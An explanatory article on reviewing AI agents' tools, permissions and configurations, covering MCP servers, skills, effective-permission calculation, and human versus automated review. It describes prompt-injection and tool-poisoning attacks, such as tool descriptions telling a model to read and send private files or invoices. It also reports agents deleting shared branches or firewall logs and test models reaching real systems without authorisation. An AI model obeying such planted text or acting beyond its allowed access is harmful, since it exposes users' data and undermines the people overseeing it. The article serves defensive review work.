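# Automated and manual review of the tools, permissions and configurations given to AI agents

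## What is reviewed and what the two kinds of review are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as looking something up, editing a file or sending a message, and using each result to choose the next action. The model only produces text. The surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, using functions that developers connect and credentials that an organisation supplies, within limits that an administrator sets. Reviewing an agent's tools, permissions and configuration means checking what harm those functions, credentials and limits would allow, before the agent runs and again when they change.

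On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on adopting AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The risks listed in its notice include privilege escalation, in which someone or something gains more access than it should have. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance describes an agent as a language model with its own input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and output stream. The reviewers described here mainly inspect the tools, permissions and data sources, and take the model as given.

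### Tools, servers, skills and configurations

A tool is a function that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as sending an email or running a command. Developers once had to connect each tool to each application by hand. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A separate program, the MCP server, offers tools to any compatible agent. The application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, is the host, which opens one connection for each server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some servers run on the user's machine, such as the one that gives access to local files, while others run on a vendor's platform, such as the one for the error-monitoring service Sentry. A reviewer can usually inspect the code of a local server, but a vendor can change the code of a remote server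 at any time, and the user may not see the change.

Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for carrying out a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presents them as a way to give a general agent specialised expertise. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the agent loads the name and description of every skill at startup, a skill's full instructions when it activates that skill, and scripts or reference files only when it needs them. A skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens (word fragments), so a reviewer who reads only those sees very little of the package.

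An agent's configuration consists of the settings that determine which tools it has, which credentials those tools use, which actions it can take without asking for approval, and what the sandbox (an isolated environment that confines a program) and the network allow.

Take, as an example, a company whose customer-support agent has six tools:

- fetch_page retrieves a web page.
- read_reviews retrieves public reviews of the company's products.
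- search_customers looks up customer records.
- read_file returns the contents of a file.
- send_email sends an email.
- post_message posts a message to a chat channel.

### How a description reaches the model and steers it

When a host connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format, sometimes with further fields. The host merges the lists from all servers into one registry for the model. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, note that the common protocols show the model only the name, description and input format, not the code behind the tool. A description therefore works as an instruction as well as documentation, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) warns that ambiguous names and overlapping tools can lead an agent to call the wrong tool or skip one it needs.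 The protocol does not check this text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, add that the input format can contain its own descriptions, which the model also reads but a hurried reviewer may miss.

Faghih and colleagues measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. They took 258 test questions that each needed one tool, and gave the model two copies of that tool with different descriptions. One description had an added sentence that called the tool the most effective function for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about seven to one. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar ratio. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one. The order of the tools also affected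 the choice. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the model Phi-4 called a tool in 45% to 92% of graph tasks, depending on which of three wordings was used to describe the tool. Both experiments used models that are small or well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger ones, but the mechanism by which a description influences a model is the same in any model that receives it as input.

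An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in content the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a support ticket in which a customer asks for help with a bug and also tells the agent to gather the logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to an outside address.

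The planted instruction can also be in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls any tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this tool poisoning and demonstrated it on the coding agent Cursor, with a number-adding tool whose description also told the model to read private files and pass on their contents. The model received the whole description, while the user saw a simplified version. *MCPTox* (2025) classes tool poisoning as a special form of prompt injection, but its experiments showed that attack texts written for a tool's output were much less effective when moved into a description, so testing only one location reveals little about the other. Texts written for descriptions worked better. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the benchmark's attacks succeeded in up to 72.8% of attempts against 20 leading models of 2025.

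### What a tool declares, what the host grants, what happens in a run

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, distinguishes three layers: a skill's declared contents, the host's policy on which tools are visible and where they may run, and an actual call and its effects. The same distinction applies to tools, and many review mistakes come from treating evidence about one layer as evidence about another.

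Declarations include names, descriptions and, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". The MCP specification's *Tools* page (2026) requires hosts to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. Formal declarations are also rare. Xiong and Zhang searched the OpenClaw skills for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, such as shell commands or access to credentials. Of 153,986 matches, only 450 came from the fields in which an author can declare a capability, and the rest came from patterns in the text.

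The host grants permissions and enforces access control, so it can give the same skill wide powers in one company and almost none in another. The skill format has an experimental field where an author can list tools the skill may use without asking, but not all hosts support it, so the same line can grant permission on one host and have no effect on another. An MCP server may also offer more tools to a caller whose credentials carry more rights. A reviewer has to consider the skill, the host and the credentials together to find the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can do, whatever the documentation declares.

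A tool does less in a single run than its permissions allow. For example, read_file is described as a tool that opens files, and the host may confine it to one folder or give it access to the whole disk. If it opens three files during a run, the log shows only those three. The log can therefore look harmless even when the tool's permissions are very dangerous.

### The five problems a review looks for

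An agent is over-privileged when it has permissions its task doesn't need. For example, an agent that only looks up orders is over-privileged if its credential can also delete them. This can happen even when everyone acted in good faith and the tool's code is good.

Malicious content is text or code that someone put into a tool or skill to do harm, such as a poisoned description or a script that copies data to an attacker. It differs from a weakness, which is a harmful mistake by an honest author. Errico and colleagues give real examples of such mistakes. A bug in the MCP server of Asana, which makes project-management software, exposed some customers' data to others. A flaw in the package mcp-remote, which has more than 437,000 downloads, let a malicious server run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it. A search for hostile wording would have missed both flaws because neither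 involved any.

A risky combination is two or more tools or skills that are each acceptable alone but together allow a harm that none allows alone. Reviewing tools one at a time cannot show whether a combination is risky. For example, the MCP blog notes that the danger of a tool that searches emails depends on what else the agent has.

Drift is a change in a tool, its description or its permissions after someone has reviewed it. For fifteen releases, the package postmark-mcp was a copy of a legitimate email tool. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent an attacker a blind copy of every email, as the security firm Koi Security discovered in September 2025. A reviewer who approved any of the first fifteen releases would not have made a mistake. This case involves both drift and malicious content, and such problems often overlap. Drift is a separate category because only repeated review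 can catch it and because it need not be malicious. For example, an update that adds a useful delete function also changes what the agent can do.

### Manual and automated review, and when each takes place

In manual review, a person examines descriptions, code and settings and judges whether they are acceptable. In automated review, a program examines them. It may use static analysis, which checks them without running anything, or dynamic analysis, which runs a tool in an isolated environment and records what it does.

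A language model used as the reviewer counts as automated review, even though it can assess ordinary prose in a way that older scanners cannot. Xiong and Zhang likewise group a scanner based on a language model with a static-analysis scanner and VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many malware detectors, and they test all three against human judgement. This grouping makes practical sense because somebody must measure the error rate of the model's verdicts, and the material under review may contain instructions aimed at the model.

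Most review happens before installation, when nothing has gone wrong yet and refusal is easy. Review at this stage can establish which calls an agent could make, but not which ones it will make. Errico and colleagues trace this limit to older software practice, in which fixed source code determined what a program would do and a reviewer could inspect that code in advance. An agent instead chooses its sequence of calls during the run, partly in response to what it reads.

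Review on change addresses drift, in which a tool changes after it has been approved. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack pattern in which a finance team connects its agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The service owner approves the server without a separate security review. The only visible change in a later update is to the tool's description, which now includes an instruction for the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices whenever it checks bank details. If the host does not require new approval when a description changes, the new text takes effect at once. Microsoft advises reviewing such changes as strictly as changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's owner writes.

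Review prompted by a change depends on noticing the change. An MCP server can notify hosts when its list of tools changes, but hosts must subscribe to these notices and the protocol does not guarantee delivery, so its documentation tells hosts to check for themselves as well. Review at intervals can catch changes that the notices miss. It can also catch changes that involve no server, such as a new credential or a folder that an administrator opened for one urgent job and forgot to close.

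The last opportunity for review is when the agent calls a tool. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and a program can apply a fixed rule at the same point, such as blocking email to outside addresses. This is the only point at which a reviewer can see the actual inputs, provided the host displays them. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog hid the private key that the call would send. Shen and colleagues also list consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests that come too often, as a threat.

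### How to measure a reviewer

People and scanners both miss problems and both raise false alarms, and the same three measures apply to each. Suppose a reviewer examines 200 tools, of which 20 have a real problem (the counts are invented):

| | Real problem | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 162 | 167 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of findings that are real (15 of 33, or 45%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds (15 of 20, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable tools that the reviewer wrongly flags (18 of 180, or 10%). Some authors instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 90%.

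Precision depends heavily on how common problems are. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false-positive rate, examined 2,000 tools of which 20 had a problem, it would still find 15 of them but also flag 198 acceptable ones, and precision would fall to 7%. Precision measured on a collection with many bad examples therefore overstates the precision to expect in a registry where most entries are fine.

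All three measures also require someone to decide what counts as a real problem. In Xiong and Zhang's study, two annotators judged 180 skills independently, without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements by discussion and ended with 69 flags. A flag meant a definite concern that warranted human review. Access to something sensitive was not enough for a flag, but flags still covered much more than malice, so a scanner that detected malware perfectly could have poor recall against them.

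## Finding out what an agent can actually do

A review begins with an inventory of the agent's tools and credentials, because a reviewer cannot judge what nobody has listed. The information is scattered across places such as a settings file on a laptop, a role in the customer database and a firewall rule, and often no single person knows all of it. Each inventory should cover one agent in one installation, since the same agent on a colleague's machine may have different servers and a different login.

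### Making the inventory

1. Find the configuration files. Some are in the user's home folder and others are inside a project, where VS Code, for example, looks for a file called mcp.json. Include the command that starts each server and any environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to a program), because these can change what the server offers.
2. List the servers, tools and skills. For each server, record its version and whether it runs locally or on a vendor's platform. Copy each tool's name, description and input format as the server sends them, since some servers let an administrator replace the published descriptions.
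3. List the credentials and their scopes. A scope is a named right that a credential carries, such as reading an organisation's list of teams. Record whose account each credential belongs to, which tools use it and who else uses it, but never the secret itself.
4. Record which actions run without asking for approval, and who can give the agent instructions.
5. Record the sandbox and network limits: which folders the agent can read and change, which outside addresses it can reach, and which programs these limits cover.
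6. Name an owner and a purpose. "Answer questions about open orders" is a useful purpose and "support" is not, because a reviewer later has to judge whether the task needs each permission.

The people who can instruct an agent belong in the inventory because they can use its permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA announced in May, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which a person with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them.

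The sandbox entry needs care because a sandbox may not cover the MCP servers. Errico and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts ran local MCP servers without a sandbox by default. Each server's code therefore had the user's access to files, the network and stored credentials, even if the user thought they were only connecting an agent to Slack. Errico and colleagues also describe organisations where all employees share one credential. The logs then show every action under the same identity, so nobody can trace an action to a person.

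### Automatic discovery and asking owners

A discovery scanner searches a machine for agents and anything people have installed in them. One example, Agent Scan from the security company Snyk, looks in the usual installation folders of thirteen products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, and reads their configuration files to find servers and skills. A security team can run it in the background at regular intervals and collect results from the whole company. Discovery is good at finding installations that people have forgotten and so wouldn't report if asked, such as a server that someone set up for a demonstration and never removed.

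The scanner's coverage differs between macOS, Linux and Windows, and it depends on files being in the folders the scanner checks. An agent that a team wrote itself, or one that runs entirely on a vendor's platform, may leave no files there.

An agent's owner can fill some of these gaps. The owner knows what the agent is for and may also know about credentials kept outside its configuration. For instance, a sample configuration from GitHub has a placeholder for the credential and prompts the user to type it in, so a reviewer cannot tell from the file whose credential it is or what it allows. But the agent's owner may not know whether a dataset suits a particular task. Michael Scott, the security chief of a company that sells data-access controls, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that often only the data's owner knows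 this.

It is therefore worth both scanning for servers and asking the owner about them, then comparing the results. If the scan finds a server the owner did not mention, that server is either forgotten or unauthorised. If the owner mentions a server the scan missed, it is somewhere the scanner cannot look, and there may be others in the same place.

Many organisations probably lack such a record, though the evidence is weak. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article names no sponsor, but the only expert it quotes works for Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, so the figures are best treated as a vendor's. They also measure what managers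 believe, which may differ from what an inventory would find.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, argues against starting with a complete inventory. He would start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt the company most, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. That is a sensible first choice, but it assumes the company already knows which agent can reach that data. A quick scan for agents, followed by a full inventory of the most sensitive one, would avoid most of the delay he worries about. He also says that an agent should not be in production if nobody can name its owner.

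### When listing the tools means running the server

A scanner has to query a server to list its tools, and a local server can't respond until it is running. Agent Scan therefore runs the command that the configuration file gives for each local server. If that command starts a malicious package, the scan runs the malicious code.

By default, Snyk's scanner shows the user the command that starts each server and runs it only if the user approves. Automated runs, where no one is present to answer, require an option that starts every server without asking. Snyk advises using that option only where someone has already verified all the commands, and running the scanner in a sandbox when the configuration comes from a third party.

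A scan that starts a server adds little risk if the host already starts that server every day. The risk is much greater when someone scans a downloaded configuration file to decide whether to trust it, because the scan may be the first time the code runs on that machine.

A careful reviewer first reads the configuration file as text, which shows what the servers are and which commands start them. They can then start the acceptable servers in a sandbox with no real credentials. Without the real credential's rights, the resulting list of tools may be incomplete, but a test account with the same rights and no real data largely solves this. Agent Scan sends skills, tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which may matter if a company's skills describe confidential procedures.

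### What an agent inherits from the GitHub server

One line in a configuration file can give an agent dozens of tools. For example, Errico and colleagues reported in 2025 that the official MCP server of GitHub, a platform where developers store and discuss code, had more than 90 tools. GitHub's (2026) documentation for version 1.4.0, from June 2026, lists 87 distinct tools, with 83 for the server that runs on the user's machine and four more for the one that GitHub hosts. Unless someone chooses a narrower set, the agent gets the default groups, which contain 41 tools. Sixteen of these can change something, for example by deleting a file, creating a repository (a project's store of code) or merging a proposed change into the code.

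The lower count does not mean that the server can do less. In October 2025 GitHub merged several tools into larger ones, so the separate tools for creating and updating an issue became two methods of issue_write (GitHub, 2025). In the June list, discussion_comment_write has six methods, one of which deletes comments. Errico and colleagues had singled out delete_workflow_run_logs as a high-risk tool. That name no longer appears, but the list includes actions_run_trigger without naming all its methods, so a reviewer would have to check the input format or the code to learn whether that tool can still delete logs. An inventory should list methods as well as tools.

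What an agent can do depends on its credentials as well as its list of tools. GitHub issues access tokens, which work like passwords, and the older "classic" tokens grant permissions in broad groups called scopes. Of the 41 default tools, 38 accept the same scope, `repo`. Reading a file and deleting a file both require it, so a classic token that lets the agent read private code also lets it delete that code wherever the account can write. If a developer supplies a personal token with this scope, the agent can also access repositories unrelated to its task. GitHub recommends separate tokens for different projects.

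The kind of token also changes which tools a reviewer sees. GitHub (2026) explained in January that the server hides tools that a classic token cannot use. With the newer fine-grained tokens, it shows every tool, and GitHub's systems block calls that the token does not allow. With a third method of signing in, the hosted server requests further scopes when a tool needs them. The list of tools may therefore overstate what an agent can do, or omit rights that a user will grant later.

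Several settings can limit the tools the server offers. In December 2025 GitHub (2025) introduced one for the hosted server that enables only the tools an administrator names, such as those for reading files and issues. A read-only mode removes every tool that writes, even one the administrator has named. But these settings are easy to misread. On the local server, naming a tool alongside a group adds that tool to the group and restricts nothing. An environment variable also overrides the groups given in the start command, so a command that appears to limit the tools may have no effect. The documentation is also inconsistent about the default groups, with five in the June list and three on GitHub's help page on configuring them. The reliable method is to start the server with the real settings and record which tools it returns.

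### Computing effective permissions

Three limits apply to each tool. An action is possible only if the tool's code can perform it, the tool's credential allows it, and the host settings, sandbox and network let it through. The agent as a whole can do anything that at least one of its tools can do. In set notation:

E = ⋃ₜ (Tₜ ∩ Cₜ ∩ Hₜ)

An agent's effective permissions are E = ⋃ₜ (Tₜ ∩ Cₜ ∩ Hₜ), where Tₜ is the set of actions that the code of tool t can perform, Cₜ is the set its credential allows, and Hₜ is the set the host, sandbox and network allow. A tool provides an action only if the action is in all three sets, and the union (⋃) combines the actions that all the tools provide. Removing a tool therefore takes away only the actions that no other tool provides.

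What a tool's credential allows depends on how the tool signs in. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* distinguishes delegated permissions, which let an application act on behalf of a user, from application permissions, which let it act in its own right. Delegated access is limited to what both the application and the user may do. For example, an application with the delegated right to update every profile in a company can do so when an administrator with that right uses it, but it cannot change a colleague's profile for an ordinary employee. Application permissions are not limited by a user's rights, so the application can reach all the data that the permission covers.

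Approval settings do not reduce the set of actions an agent can take, because an action that needs a person's approval is still possible. It is more useful to divide the set into actions that run unattended and actions that wait for approval.

The calculation is harder for general-purpose tools. Errico and colleagues describe an official server for the database company Snowflake that includes a tool for running any database query. The tool's code imposes almost no limits, so they have to come from the credential. Errico and colleagues recommend narrower tools, such as one that returns a given month's revenue using a query the data team has approved. The calculation is harder still for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because it can use any credential it can find on the machine, including those meant for other tools.

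A reviewer should also record when each service checks permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that if a system checks only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. In such a system, C is the set of rights the credential had when the agent started, which may be larger than its current set.

### The same six tools with two accounts

Suppose the customer-support agent from the previous section belongs to a manager responsible for one country (all numbers are invented). The company has 40,000 customers, and the agent's application has permission to read all their records in its database. The manager can read 12,000 of them from her own account. If the agent signs in on her behalf, it can read only the 12,000 records that both she and the application may read. If it signs in as the application instead, it can read all 40,000, including those she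 can't. A dedicated account restricted to customers with an open ticket would reduce the number of readable records to 300.

| Tool | With the manager's own account | With a dedicated narrow account |
|---|---|---|
| fetch_page | Any public page, and internal pages open to her login | Any public page |
| read_reviews | Public reviews | Public reviews |
| search_customers | Full records of 12,000 customers | Name, email address and order status of 300 customers |
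| read_file | Her documents and shared folders, including staff appraisals | One folder of help articles |
| send_email | Email to anyone, in her name | Email to anyone, from the support address |
| post_message | Every channel she belongs to | One support channel |

The host could also let the agent use the manager's account and restrict read_file to the help articles. That would give the same result for that tool, but only that setting would protect the staff appraisals, so a mistake in it would expose them.

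The manager's account can also read and delete her email. None of the six tools does this, so these rights are not among the agent's effective permissions. They would be if someone added a tool that could send any request to the mail system, even with the same credential. Unused rights are therefore worth recording alongside the effective permissions.

Scott says he first wants to know whether an agent has its own identity or uses a person's. He argues that an agent should not automatically receive everything its user can access, because it may complete a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives examples of agents designed with too much access, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

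An agent with a dedicated account can still have broad access. An article contributed to The Hacker News by Wing Security, which sells products for monitoring agents, describes a marketing agent that can see a wide range of customer data because it serves many roles. A new employee with deliberately limited rights asks it to analyse why customers leave, and receives sensitive details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself. The example seems to be illustrative, and the article gives no evidence of how often this happens, but the exposure follows directly from the agent using its own permissions instead of the employee's. When several people share such an agent, the reviewer should compare its permissions with the rights of the least privileged person who can use it.

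### Testing the isolation

The calculation depends on accurate limits, but people often take the sandbox and network limits on trust. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of tests that measure its models' hacking ability, and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had led to a misconfiguration that left the connection open, and neither company knew it was open. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July.

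Anthropic writes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The same check applies to any agent, because telling an agent in its instructions that it has no internet access does not restrict the network, and neither does recording this in an inventory. Where a vendor runs part of the environment, each side may assume that the other has closed the connection, so the inventory should name the person responsible for each limit.

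The test has to run in the agent's own environment and under its account, because a check from an administrator's laptop doesn't go through the same controls. For the support agent with the narrow account, a tester could try to open a harmless file outside the help folder and look up a test customer who has no open ticket. Both attempts should fail. The tester should also try something the agent is allowed to do, because a broken connection could also make the forbidden attempts fail. The inventory can then record the date and result of each test instead of an assumption.

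Such tests find access that someone left open by mistake. They would not have revealed the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models used to leave their test environment in the separate incident that prompted Anthropic's review.

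## Reviewing tools and permissions by hand

Once the inventory is complete, the reviewer decides whether the agent should have each tool, and with what limits. It helps to work out what the task needs before reading the vendor's description, because a persuasive description can lead the reviewer to look for reasons to agree with it.

### Six steps from task to decision

1. Write down the task in one sentence, including whose data it involves and who receives the result.
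2. Justify each permission against that sentence by asking which part of the task would fail without it. "It may be useful later" is not a justification.
3. Read the full description that the model receives, including any text inside the input format. Take it from the server's own output, because an approval screen may shorten it.
4. Read the code that touches credentials, the network or the shell (the program that runs typed commands). Find each place where the tool reads a password, opens a connection or starts another program, and trace which inputs can reach it.
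5. Ask what the worst single call would do. Assume that the inputs come from an attacker, or from an agent that has misunderstood its task.
6. Grant the tool as it is, narrow it, put it behind approval or refuse it. Write down the reasons and the version.

If a vendor runs the server and the reviewer can't read its code, the safe assumption is that the tool can do anything its credential allows.

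The worst tool call an agent could make can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's.

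At the last step, narrowing a tool is usually better than requiring approval, because a limit applies to every call and approval works only if somebody reads the request. Approval suits actions that the task needs only rarely and where a mistake would be serious. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*, by an executive at the access-management vendor JumpCloud, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that may need to read documents and update some fields, but should wait for approval before changing a supplier's bank details. Refusal is right when the task doesn't need the tool, or when nobody can limit the tool to the part that the task needs.

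An approval rule also has to cover every route to the same harm. In simulations reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the system had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

### Two of the six tools, reviewed in full

Suppose the customer-support agent has the dedicated narrow account and must answer customers' questions about their own open orders by email. The details of both tools are invented.

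The description of search_customers reads "Search customer records by name, email address or order number." Its input format has a field for the search text and another for the maximum number of results, with a note that 0 returns every match. The code reads the database password, opens one connection to the customer database and starts no other program. It also copies every result to a log in a folder that sixty employees can open. The worst single call is an empty search with the maximum set to 0, which would return the names, email addresses and order statuses of all 300 customers and copy them to the log. The reviewer writes:

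> search_customers, version 2.3, should be narrowed. The agent needs it to look up the order of the customer who wrote in, but never needs two customers' records at once. The tool should take a ticket number instead of a free search and return only the record attached to that ticket. The log should store the ticket number instead of the record, because most people who can open the log have no reason to see customers' details. Lookups should not require approval, because the agent makes one for every ticket and customers expect it to.

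The code for send_email opens any file whose path appears in the attachment field, and the server runs outside the sandbox. The tool can therefore attach files that read_file cannot open, including the one that holds the mail account's password. The worst single call would email that password to a stranger, and nobody could recall the email. A reviewer who read only the tool's description and input format might still grant it, because the description is "Send an email from the support address" and the input format has unalarming fields for the recipient, copies, blind copies, subject, text and attachments.

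> send_email, version 1.8, should be narrowed, with approval required in one case. The agent has to reply to the customer who opened the ticket. It has no reason to send copies or attach files, so the tool should not have those fields, and it should take the recipient's address from the ticket. About four customers a day ask for a reply at a different address. A support employee should approve those replies because the request may come from an impostor. The approval screen must show both addresses and the full text. Requiring approval for every email would not work because nobody would properly read 250 a day. The remaining risk is that the agent may send wrong information to the right customer.

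Neither decision settles whether the two tools are safe together.

### What people judge well

The rule about the second address depends on things that appear in neither the description nor the code, such as why a customer might want a reply at another address and how an impostor would exploit that. Human reviewers are most useful for questions like these, because they can understand how a business works and judge whether a purpose is legitimate, whether a safeguard is adequate and who may receive a piece of information.

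*BARC-Bench* (2026), a set of 110 test tasks in which ordinary requests have risky consequences, uses human reviewers for these judgements. They read each request alongside the supporting records and assess the goal, the consequence of the action and, where the task discloses information, what the audience is entitled to receive. For example, if a record lists an approval as pending but the user says it arrived this morning, the record may be out of date. If the company requires written sign-off, however, the agent has good reason to check further. A program that only compared the request with the record would not distinguish these two cases.

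Xiong and Zhang's annotators made similar judgements about skills. They cleared a skill if its purpose, its safeguards and its description of what it does all looked adequate, and they could also answer that there wasn't enough evidence to decide. That third answer is worth copying, because a reviewer limited to yes or no may approve a tool they couldn't properly examine. The annotators also had concerns about some skills that no scanner had flagged.

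Consent is also hard for programs to judge, whereas the person who gave an instruction knows what they meant by it. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated classifier had let through, and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

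People sometimes disagree about whether an agent had authority to make a change. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged this for 106 changes in simulated office tasks. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The majority erred only by allowing too much, accepting 6 of the 58 changes that the study's reference labels classed as unauthorised and rejecting none of the 48 authorised ones. Three volunteers are too few to show how well experts would do, but the result is a good reason to get a second opinion on doubtful cases.

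### What people miss

As the Cursor demonstration showed, a screen may leave out part of what the model receives. Text can also contain invisible characters, or characters that change the direction of writing to disguise a command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the program around a model, recommends displaying such characters as codes and scrolling to the end of a request. It also warns that a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command, so the program should show its own warning first. These precautions also suit a review before installation, because a harmful sentence may come after several pages of routine instructions.

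Code that runs indirectly is harder to spot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some involved both). One request was to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. Similarly, a tool with ten harmless-looking lines can start a script that downloads another script, so the reviewer has to follow each step to its end.

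A standing permission can also allow more than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without the user's approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with `python` or `node`. Anthropic considers such a rule essentially the same as allowing any command, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A rule that allows only one code formatter is much safer.

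Even careful reviewers can have too much to read. Xiong and Zhang found 65,175 skills in OpenClaw's registry, which would take one person more than six working years to read at ten minutes each. A company that reviews only what it installs has far less to read, but a single server can still add dozens of tools.

Reviewers also miss changes made since their last review, because few people remember a tool's description well enough to notice one new sentence. If reviewers save the exact text and code of the version they approved, a program can compare it with the current version.

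### How closely people read what they approve

Researchers measured this problem on phones long before AI agents existed. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others choose and install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% looked at the permissions. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that the installation page listed any. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Ten laboratory participants knew about the list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it.

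The timing matches that of a review before installation, but the participants were ordinary phone users who wanted an app, so their poor understanding is weak evidence about security specialists. Specialists are more likely to share the users' habit of skipping a warning that appears for almost every app than to share their poor understanding.

Research on managers comes closer to expert review. Many companies periodically ask managers to confirm which access rights their staff still need. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten specialists what share of rights in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their answers averaged 22.8%. They also cite a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2%. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the figures come from different organisations and the first is an estimate.

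The researchers then gave 102 students a list of 160 access rights in a fictional marketing department. Half of the rights were excessive, and a one-page document contained enough information to identify them. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per right. Of the rights they kept, 21.6% were excessive. One student accepted everything and another rejected everything. Preselecting "reject" led to more rejections but did not make the decisions more accurate.

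Baumer and colleagues suggest that managers in real companies approve too many rights because, if they remove one that someone needs, that person soon complains and the manager takes the blame. Keeping an unnecessary right causes no immediate trouble, and the manager shares responsibility for it with everyone who approved it before.

In this experiment, as in a review before installation, the participants had a list, a stated purpose and no other work to do. But they were students, and they read the names of rights, not code. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the review software used in the study.

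Paying attention to approval requests in coding agents is harder, because they interrupt other work. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The classifier Anthropic compared them with blocked 89% of the same commands.

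Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The fall during a session looks like fatigue, but it may also have occurred partly because testers who clicked through quickly reached the later requests more often. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few requests.

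In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People seem to engage more when they can see the purpose and the whole course of action, though they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

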